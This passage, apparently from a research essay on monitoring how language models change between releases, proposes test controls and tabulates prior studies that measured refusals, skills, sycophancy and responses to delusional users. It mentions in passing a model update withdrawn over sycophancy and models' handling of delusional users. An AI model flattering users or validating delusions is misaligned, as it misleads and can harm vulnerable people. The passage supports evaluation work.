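- **Plasticity.** Each round of tests should include a probe like the one with Vietnamese.
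- **Controls.** A frozen copy of the release version should take every test alongside the current one. If its score changes too, the test or the evaluator has changed.

Nobody seems to have published a record like this. The table shows how far the closest observations fall short. None of them measured plasticity.

| Source | Times observed | What it measured | What is public about the training in between |
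|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two versions, three months apart | Refusals, opinions, skills | Almost nothing |
| *ChatLog* | Several months of 2023 | Skills | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI | One update and its withdrawal | User ratings and general tests, but not sycophancy | An outline of the changes |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two dates, two months apart | Responses to delusional users | Almost nothing |
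| Jackson and colleagues | Successive updates, hours apart | Coding performance, edit rates, user reactions | The method and some of the rewards |

Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Naser that traced moral values across released versions of 14 models, and notes that none of the outside studies reviewed reports the smallest change it could have detected. Longer records exist for simpler systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of machine data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Because those models predict maintenance needs and do not refuse requests, Feuerriegel could evaluate them by accuracy, forgetting and cost. For a language model, only the developer has the weights and training logs needed for a full record.
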